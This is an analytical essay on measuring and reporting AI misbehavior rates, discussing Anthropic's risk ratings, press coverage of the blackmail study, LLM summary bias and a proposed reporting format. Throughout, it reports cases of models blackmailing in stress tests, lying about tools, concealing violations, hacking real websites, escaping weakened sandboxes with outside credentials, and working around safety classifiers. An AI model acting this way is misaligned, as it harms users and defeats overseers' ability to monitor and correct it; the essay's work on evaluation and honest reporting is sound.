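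A few events can also be enough to cause severe harm. Expected harm is the expected number of events multiplied by the average damage from each. A behavior that occurs once in a million uses and costs $10 million each time has the same expected cost, $10 per use, as one that occurs once in a hundred uses and costs $1,000. A company may be able to absorb the $1,000 losses as a running expense and still go bankrupt the first time it loses $10 million.

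Failures can also come all at once. Copies of a model are identical, so a request that makes one copy misbehave may do the same to the rest. Suppose a company gives 1,000 copies the same task, and the model's average misbehavior rate is 0.1%. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do, more than ten failures would be extremely unlikely. If failure instead depends entirely on the task, and one task in 1,000 triggers it, there is a 99.9% chance that no copy fails and a 0.1% chance that all of them do, so the company needs a plan for 1,000 simultaneous failures.

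Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that risk is often concentrated in a small share of requests. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. If the requests have different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one misbehavior becomes

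1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A small test can miss failures that appear at scale. A test of 1,000 requests will probably not include the most dangerous request in a million, but a released model that receives a million requests will probably receive one that dangerous. As use grows, the same failure has more chances to occur, and the worst requests are likely to be more dangerous than any in the test.

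Jones and colleagues tried to forecast how likely the worst request in a large set would be to elicit a harmful response. They converted each request's elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores in a test set. When they plotted these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that scored at least as high, the points lay close to a straight line, which they extended to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

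The method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that if the test lacks a rare kind of request, the line describes only the other requests.

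A model that answers a request safely once can still answer it harmfully if asked many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

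The 74% is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 10,000 attempts, which a reader could easily mistake for a misbehavior rate. A request with a 0.01% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in that many attempts 63% of the time. But the result matters if an attacker can freely repeat a request. It also shows differences between models that look alike on a single attempt, since Phi-4 rose from 1.0% to only 27% with repeated attempts.

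Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is about 0.01%. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 replies, which makes it more practical for developers to publish a rate when they might otherwise report seeing no failures.

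### The case against treating every instance as proof

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) argues that much of the evidence for AI scheming is too weak to establish a tendency. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. The paper compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

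A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such episodes without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs made by another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in stories about AI. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

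They compare a single case of misconduct to a tennis player calling an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of calls can show which. A model's misbehavior may likewise reflect a lasting tendency or a quirk of one prompt.

Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the blackmail scenario reveals relatively little about how often models would blackmail people in the real world, because it left the model no other way out. They also object to treating any departure from perfect behavior as a finding. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may sometimes follow one instruction and sometimes the other. This looks like resistance to shutdown, but the same inconsistency would alarm nobody if the instructions conflicted over which of two desserts to recommend.

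They argue that researchers must assess evidence without bias, however serious the outcome, and that the possibility of catastrophe doesn't justify accepting just any evidence of scheming. This is a good rule for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't settle what to do. A developer might think there is only a 5% chance that an incident reflects a real tendency and still reasonably take away the model's access to customer data during the investigation.

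The Mythos Preview cases avoid some of these criticisms. Anthropic gave an upper limit for their frequency, described several separate incidents, and found signs associated with concealment in the model's internal activity during them. Summerfield and colleagues would still urge caution about the model's written reasoning, which may only partly reflect how it reached its answer. The cases are good evidence that earlier versions could conceal a violation without being told to, but weak evidence of how often the model would do so in another company's work.

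Readers who are alarmed by every nonzero rate will also miss when a model improves or, more seriously, gets worse. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell from 450 to 176 per million replies, while lies about tools rose from 650 to 2,068 per million.

If the press and customers react to every disclosed incident in the same way, they may also discourage disclosure. A company that searches a million conversations will find more kinds of misbehavior than one that searches a thousand, so it would look worse for searching harder, and its competitors would learn to search less. This is an argument from incentives, and the pressure does not always prevent disclosure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for publishing such incidents, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from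 the previous six months. But the incentive is still a good reason to judge a disclosed incident by its frequency and severity, and to ask a company that reports no incidents how hard it looked.

### Which argument fits which behavior

For mild failures that users can notice and correct, such as needless requests for confirmation, the expected number of events should determine how much we worry. We learn almost nothing of interest from a single case, and a fall from 450 to 176 per million is good news.

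Lying about tools and fabricating facts are more serious, but they happen often enough for us to count them, so the rate is still the best guide. The damage depends on whether someone checks the answer. A rate of 0.2% may be tolerable for a person looking for a restaurant but unacceptable for a company that uses the model to process a million invoices without review.

A low rate most deserves alarm when the harm is severe and irreversible, such as destroying a hospital's records or helping someone make a biological weapon. A confirmed case of such harm justifies precautions before anyone has measured the rate precisely. The rate still matters afterward, because it helps show whether the precautions worked and whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

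A low measured rate of concealment or interference with monitoring is weak reassurance, because successful concealment lowers the count. But these are also the behaviors for which observers most easily mistake an error for a plan, so the standards of Summerfield and colleagues matter most here. An investigator should try to reproduce the case and rule out a misunderstood instruction, while the developer limits what the model can do unsupervised.

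When a behavior has appeared only in a stress test, a 50% rate is a reason to find out how often the triggering situation occurs in real use. If it almost never arises by accident, few users will encounter the behavior. An estimate of how often it arises can become outdated when companies give models more access to email, money or code. The estimate also doesn't apply to an attacker who can create the situation on purpose, since each attempt would have a 50% chance of producing the behavior.

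## Risk words, headlines and AI summaries

Most people probably learn about an AI model's misbehavior from a news story or a chatbot rather than a system card. By then, the developer has often summarized its test results and safeguards as a verdict such as "low risk", and a journalist or an AI model has summarized that verdict again. Anthropic has published several such verdicts on its own models since October 2025, so readers can compare their wording over time and with the press coverage.

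### Anthropic's misalignment rating

The rating describes the risk that a model with extensive access inside a powerful organization, such as an AI company or a government, misuses that access in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might tamper with safety research or hide flaws in important code. The first rating in the table comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

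| Date | Rating | Main models covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Models in use in summer 2025 |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Low | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 |

In April, Anthropic thought the risk was higher than before but still called it "very low". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) added a comparison with earlier models to show the increase. Readers could tell from this that the risk had risen, but not whether it had risen by a tenth or tripled.

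The ratings also cover slightly different risks. In February, Anthropic included harm from innocent mistakes a model makes in high-stakes situations. In April, it excluded innocent mistakes. It also excluded use by customers, because only a few of them had access to the model.

Neither the February summary of findings nor the April overview gives a numerical range for "very low", though both quantify severity. Anthropic prioritizes actions that could greatly increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, for example by raising it 50% or more above what it would otherwise be. Readers therefore have some idea of how bad the outcome would be, but not of how probable Anthropic thinks it is.

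The word "risk" also causes confusion. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's August definition of risk as the expected amount of catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This amount depends on severity as well as probability. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described Anthropic's February rating as a "very low" chance of such harm, which treats the rating as a probability.

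### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). But the company also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It chose "low" because it had become less certain.

Anthropic thus used one word for both the size of the risk and its confidence in that estimate. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists report the two separately. Readers who see only the change from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or the evidence of their safety weakened. A more dangerous model may need tighter restrictions, while weaker evidence calls for better tests.

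In February, Anthropic had stated the level of risk and its uncertainty separately for a different danger. It rated the risk that its models would help someone make novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Raising a rating because of uncertainty can still be reasonable. Suppose a company's analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, but the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1%. Its overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, eleven times the analysis's figure. If Anthropic reasoned this way, "low" was its best estimate, and a sentence explaining why that rating was higher than the arguments supported would have helped readers.

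Anthropic's analysis relied partly on the claim that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, which it had reason to doubt. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company had run an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Models hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic did not notice until it carried out a large review of past tests.

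Anthropic had also discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors for eleven months. The Next Web reports that the company then retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". The February models had not changed, but Anthropic now knew that one of the safeguards behind the original rating had a gap.

### Words in place of numbers

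Anthropic explained its reluctance to give a number most directly in the August report's section on automated research, which covers the risk that AI greatly speeds up technical progress. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company says that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind, so there are also no cases to count.

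A risk word may also let people who disagree approve the same document. Sherman Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility" with very different odds in mind. At Anthropic's request, an instance of Claude reviewed the draft and wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic's staff may have disagreed less than Kent's colleagues did, but a one-word rating can't show how much.

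The lack of numbers is a bigger problem when an argument combines several ratings. Anthropic's August argument sorts misalignment into kinds, such as misalignment it already knows about and unknown misalignment that would affect a wide range of situations. For each kind, it calculates

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

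According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic rates these factors as high, low and low for known misalignment. Suppose "high" means 90% and harm is measured as a share of a full catastrophe. If each "low" means 10%, the product of the three factors is 0.9%. If each means 1%, the product is 0.009%, a hundredth as much. Readers can't tell which is closer to what Anthropic meant, and the post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy".

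Some of the ratings also seem hard to reconcile. In August, Anthropic concluded that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely", based on four arguments. It judged that two of them supported only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they are reasonably independent. At least some of these four arguments depend on the same assumption, that models can't hide misbehavior well enough to escape monitoring.

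Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's total includes the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, which the company rates as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low". Anthropic could answer that its "low" includes anything lower, as "unlikely" includes "very unlikely" on the climate scale. Without published ranges, readers can't tell whether it does.

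Mowshowitz leans toward "medium", and he thinks the final rating is somewhat impressionistic because nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium". If he and Anthropic had both given a range, readers could tell whether they disagree about how dangerous the models are or only about what the words mean.

### METR's separate judgments

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews are useful because they give separate judgments on questions that a one-word rating combines.

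In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that rating. The review found several significant problems with the rigor of the analysis, but none with how much information Anthropic had provided.

METR distinguished between what the report's evidence could support and what METR itself believed. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with "very low". That doesn't mean the risk was higher, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion, and a reviewer may know of better evidence for it.

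METR also separated the size of the risk from whether Anthropic's models had passed a warning threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI's contribution to research, as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had passed the early warning threshold by then.

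The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also seen a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

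Readers can also take a number as a yes-or-no answer. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" learns that Anthropic was below the threshold, but can't tell whether the speedup was 1.2 or 1.97. Similarly, a developer with a misbehavior rate of 4.9% could report only that it was below a limit of 5%.

A reviewer's access to evidence affects how much confidence its verdict deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but that it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. METR had much more non-public data for the November review. A news story that said only "METR reviewed the report" would make the two reviews sound equally thorough.

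### The blackmail study in the press

Journalists covering Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study had rates to report, but many readers still got a poor idea of how much the models differed. Fortune reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, and that DeepSeek-R1 had the "lowest rate at 79%". That wording suggests that every model used blackmail in at least 79% of runs.

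But 79% was the lowest rate only among the five models in the chart at the top of Anthropic's post. Some of the 16 models in the full comparison had rates near zero. Anthropic's choice of chart made the mistake easier to make, though the caption referred readers to the complete results.

Fortune did tell readers that the models faced a threat to their goals or existence. VentureBeat left out the range, and The Jerusalem Post confused runs with scenarios. An accurate short version would be only one clause longer than Fortune's: "Blackmail rates ranged from about zero to 96% across 16 models in a scenario built to provoke it."

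These examples can't show how often the press misreports misbehavior rates. Nobody appears to have studied this systematically for AI, but researchers have for health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

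The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. But it suggests that how a developer words its own summary matters a great deal. Journalists who wrote about the blackmail study came to a five-model chart before the full one.

### The August report in the press

Most journalists correctly reported the August report's one-word rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* gave the change from "very low" to "low" and cited the cybersecurity incidents, but didn't mention that Anthropic thought its arguments still supported "very low". Readers could reasonably have concluded that the company had found its models to be more dangerous, when it mainly said it was less sure.

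Earlier coverage makes the change even harder to follow. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* described the risk as "low, but not negligible", leaving out "very". Someone who read both stories would have seen "low" in February and then an increase to "low" in August. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* kept the February wording exactly. Anthropic itself blurred the distinction in its February risk report, where it summed up four ratings, three of them "very low", by saying that risks were low in each category.

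SiliconANGLE also reported the new rating correctly but applied it to the wrong danger. It said the rating was for "Threat Model 2", which it described as covering "smaller hazards" than catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. In the August report, misalignment is threat model 1, and the rating is specifically about catastrophic harm. SiliconANGLE's readers would have thought Anthropic saw a low risk of minor damage.

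Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) summarized SiliconANGLE's article and repeated both the wrong label and the description of smaller hazards. SC Media's readers were security professionals, who might have used the rating to decide how much access to give a model.

Both outlets also reported that three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during tests, but neither said how many opportunities the models had. Mowshowitz's figures give three incidents in 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, or about 2 per 100,000. Reporting that rate would have helped readers see that the attacks were rare, though not harmless, since they affected real websites and went unnoticed at first.

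The Next Web gave the fullest account of the change in rating. It quoted Anthropic's statement about "very low" and reported the disagreement inside the company. But it called the rating a "number" and said that Anthropic had changed it because of uncertainty and "not new evidence". The article had just cited the cybersecurity incidents as the reason, and incidents that make a company doubt its safeguards are evidence.

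The Next Web's headline gave a denominator, the 133 million chats that contractors had with the biological weapons filters off, but no numerator. According to the article, Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

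The 133 million figure is a fair measure of how much activity the filters missed, but readers who see it in a headline could easily take it to mean 133 million dangerous conversations. Adding "no clear misuse found" would have corrected this, although readers would also need to know that an AI model did most of the searching.

### How language models interpret probability words

When a person asks a chatbot how risky a model is, the chatbot has to interpret the developer's words and then choose its own. If the developer says only that misbehavior is "unlikely", the chatbot can repeat the word or supply a number the developer never gave.

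Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the numbers that models and people assign to words such as "probably" and "maybe". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some words but not for others. The models' estimates also changed when the prompts mentioned a man or a woman, or when they were written in Chinese. A chatbot could therefore give two users different impressions of the same safety report.

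A model's beliefs can also influence how it interprets expressions of uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten language models what probability a speaker had in mind when expressing uncertainty about a statement. Seven interpreted the words much as people do. But the models' answers depended on whether the statement was true, even though the task was to report the speaker's belief. This affected models considerably more than it affected people.

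In a safety report, this bias could matter most for the claims readers care most about. A model trained on many stories about AI blackmail might read "unlikely" as a higher probability in "blackmail is unlikely" than in "formatting errors are unlikely". Human readers have a similar bias, since their views on climate change affected how they read the IPCC's words. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so newer ones may do better or differ from people in other ways.

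These results give developers another reason to include the rate in the sentence itself. A chatbot can copy a figure such as "4 of 2,000 test conversations (0.2%)", but like a human reader, it has to guess the rate from "rarely" alone.

### Overgeneralized summaries

A summary can copy a figure correctly and still leave out the conditions that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it made a broader claim than the original. A model could do this by dropping a limit on who or what the finding applied to, changing a past result into a present-tense fact, or turning a description into a recommendation.

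Most of the models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for AI summaries as for summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Models were about twice as likely to overgeneralize when told to avoid inaccuracies as when simply asked for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest prompts that require models to report findings indirectly and in the past tense, which makes it harder to present one study's result as a general truth.

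The same changes would badly distort a misbehavior rate. "Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs when it faced replacement and had a conflicting goal" could become "Claude Opus 4 blackmails users 96% of the time". The second version keeps the correct percentage but drops the test conditions, which turns a stress-test rate into a claim about ordinary use. Peters and Chin-Yee studied mostly medical and other scientific texts, so nobody yet knows how often this happens with safety reports.

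A summary can also add a cause that the source did not give. The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes summaries labeled as AI-generated. One of them, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), said that Anthropic would not release Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release.

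Safety may have played some part in the decision, and Mowshowitz lists danger among several plausible reasons. But the AI summary presented danger as the company's reason. Axios' headline also mentioned rising risks and the unreleased model together, but it didn't claim that one explained the other. Readers of the summary would have thought Anthropic had judged Model 2 too dangerous to release, which is a much stronger finding than a rating of "low".

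AI models can also catch overstatement when they have access to the underlying evidence. For its review of the August draft, Claude could search Anthropic's code, internal documents and some staff messages. The Next Web reports that Claude found the misalignment assessment candid and largely faithful, but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted this criticism as fair, and Claude noted its conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A chatbot with only a news story can't make this kind of check, because it can't recover the rate, range or conditions that the reporter left out.

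## A reporting format worked through on one result

In November 2026, Anthropic published results from a test in which its models worked inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (covered in Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5 in 39%.

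The shortest published version of this result is the headline *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). "Fewer" is correct if the comparison is with Mythos 5, but it would also be correct if the rate had fallen only from 39% to 38%. The article's one-line summary adds "in controlled testing", so readers are at least less likely to think the model broke out of a customer's computer.

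The reporting format below is a new proposal based on research on readers and on testing. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

### What existing standards cover

STREAM, a 2025 standard for describing evaluations in AI model reports, comes with a three-page template. Developers following it explain what a test measured, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. STREAM's first version covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so a developer would have to adapt it to report misbehavior rates.

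Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) deals with the statistics. Miller recommends printing a standard error with every score, comparing two models question by question when both answered the same questions, and allowing for questions that come in related groups. The last point could matter a great deal for sandbox tests. Suppose 360 scenarios are really 36 situations with ten variants each. A model that takes the password in one variant will probably take it in the others, so the 360 results contain less information than they seem to. The usual correction divides the number of scenarios by

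1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of variants per situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the 360 scenarios are worth about 65 independent ones. The 95% interval around 3.1% would then run from about 1 to 11%.

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of evidence for research on humanlike misbehavior such as deception. It distinguishes claims about what a model did, the practical effect of that behavior and what inside the model caused it, each of which needs different support. The sandbox percentages support a claim of the first kind. They don't show how much damage the behavior would do at a real company, or whether the models were pursuing a goal, had misread their instructions or were taking the quickest way to finish.

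Gupta and colleagues also scored one set of model replies repeatedly, changing the AI grader and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. The share of misaligned replies ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. In another experiment, they trained a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned afterward. A rate of a few percent can therefore partly reflect the grader or a harmless side effect of training. A sandbox test should include control scenarios in which the model has permission to use the outside file, to show how often the grader raises a false alarm.

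These standards mainly help an expert check a result and give much less guidance on how an ordinary reader will interpret it. The format tries to cover both.

### Nine elements

The table applies each element to the sandbox result and gives its cost in words.

| Element | Wording | Words | Why include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior and severity | Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, which could expose private data in real work | 19 | Readers read the same probability word differently when the outcome is worse |
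| Condition | in tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox | 7 | Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate ranged from 0 to 96% depending on the condition |
| Count and denominator | in 3.1% of at least 359 scenarios | 7 | Readers understand numbers more accurately than words |
| Interval | 95% interval about 1.7 to 5.4% | 6 | With few runs, chance can move a rate a long way |
| Defined word | common (1 to 10%) | 4 | Readers do better with the range in the sentence than in a separate table |
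| Comparison | compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 | 11 | People find a number hard to judge alone |
| Type of rate | This is a stress-test rate, not a forecast for ordinary use | 11 | Evaluators build stress tests to provoke the behavior |
| Confidence | Confidence is moderate for this test and low for ordinary use | 11 | Readers confuse likelihood with the quality of the evidence |
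| Action | If the upper end exceeds 5%, the model works without stored passwords | 12 | Customers need to know what follows from the rate |

All nine elements take 88 words, which fits in a system card but not in a headline. The evidence is strongest for printing the number and the comparison, and weakest for the action, which nobody appears to have tested on readers of AI safety reports.

**Behavior and severity.** "Used credentials or files" covers both opening a stray document and logging in with somebody else's password. A developer should count these separately if it can. A severity rating needs little space. An outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic called the incident "low severity" in the model's system card. The rating would be more useful with a definition of "low".

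**Condition.** Anthropic noted in its account of the AISI cybersecurity exercise that the safeguards it ships with general-release models were off. Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so without this detail a Fable customer can't tell whether a rate measured on Mythos applies to Fable.

**Count and denominator.** Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. The sandbox result needs a denominator too. The three percentages give only a lower limit. If the models faced equal numbers of scenarios and each percentage is a simple share, there were at least 359 scenarios per model, because no smaller number can produce both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359, the counts would be 11 and 12. The developer knows the actual number and should report it.

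The denominator should also count only real opportunities to misbehave. The three hacking incidents from Anthropic's first review amount to about 2 per 100,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The wider search found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, a rate about 2,500 times lower, although the models had not changed. The wider search is good evidence that few similar incidents went unnoticed, but its transcript count is a poor denominator for how often a model breaks into a system when it has the chance.

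**Interval and comparison.** With the smallest possible sample, the intervals for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 overlap almost completely, so the result is no basis for preferring either model. If their true rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, a test would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference between 3.1% and 39% is far too large to be due to chance.

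The comparison rates must come from the same test. In Anthropic's Siren test, the rate for Mythos 5 was 25.8%, well below the 39% in the November test. The scenarios, the definition of misuse or the settings may have differed. Comparing the new 3.1% with the Siren figure would give an eightfold improvement, instead of the nearly thirteenfold improvement within the November test.

The **defined word** for 3.1% on the European side-effect scale is "common". Patients took that word to mean about 34% on average, which is close to the rate for Mythos 5. The word could therefore make readers overestimate the rate even when the number is given, so it should come after the number and appear only in documents whose readers know the scale. It is also the first element to cut.

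**Type of rate.** The closest published deployment figure is for the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's monitoring detected it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The system card says these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. Most completions give a model no reason to break a rule, so neither figure can be used in place of the other.

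**Confidence.** Confidence is low for ordinary use, partly because evaluation awareness apparently affected Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. Outside review raises confidence only in what the reviewer examined. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release, but its agreement with Anthropic covered the model's ability to do AI research, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Calling the sandbox rate "independently evaluated" would therefore be misleading.

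An overall risk rating can't replace these elements. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as posing "very low" alignment risk. In the September card for Opus 5.5, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". A reader who saw only these ratings would think Opus 5.5 was the worse behaved of the two, although its sandbox rate was about a twelfth as high. The ratings are consistent with the rates because the ratings concern catastrophic harm, and Anthropic had become less certain between the two assessments.

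### How much precision each reader needs

Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who studies health communication, argued in a 2013 paper that how precise risk information should be depends on what the patient needs to do with it. Sometimes a patient only needs to know that a side effect can happen, or which of two treatments carries more risk. A patient weighing a treatment's benefit against its harm may need the actual probabilities. Readers given more precision than they can use may miss the main point.

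Most members of the public won't be deciding whether to give Mythos 5.2 a company's passwords. They need a rough size, the condition and a comparison:

> In tests that deliberately left gaps in the model's restrictions, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in about 3 of 100 scenarios, as did Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 did so in 39 of 100.

If a writer leaves out Opus 5.5, readers might credit the new model with an improvement that had already appeared in an earlier one.

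A specialist who wants to check or reuse the result needs a table row. The counts and intervals below assume 359 scenarios per model.

| Model | Rate | Count | 95% interval | Band | Type of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 11 | 1.7 to 5.4% | 1 to 10% | Stress test |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 12 | 1.9 to 5.8% | 1 to 10% | Stress test |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 140 | 34 to 44% | 10 to 50% | Stress test |

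A developer should add columns for the number of runs per scenario, the safeguards in place and the grader's error rates, because readers can't work these out from the percentages.

A company deciding whether to let the model handle its email falls between these two groups. It doesn't need the grader's error rates if someone it trusts has checked them, but it needs to know what misbehavior rate would be too high.

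### Action thresholds

An action threshold is a rate at which a developer or customer has promised to do something, such as withholding passwords from the model. One way to set it is to compare the cost of a precaution with the damage it prevents. Suppose a precaution costs C per task and a misuse costs L on average. If a tempting situation arises in a share s of tasks and the model misbehaves in a share p of those situations, the precaution pays for itself when

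s × p × L > C

The threshold for p is therefore C/(sL). If having a person approve each task costs $0.25, a misuse costs $500 and the situation arises in 1 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 5%. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are below it, and Mythos 5 is far above it. If the situation arises in 1 of 20 tasks, the threshold falls to 1% and all three models need supervision. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that approval catches every misuse and that the misuse rate in real work is the same as in the test.

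Whoever sets a threshold should set it before seeing the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses a case where the threshold was unclear. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts with difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it.

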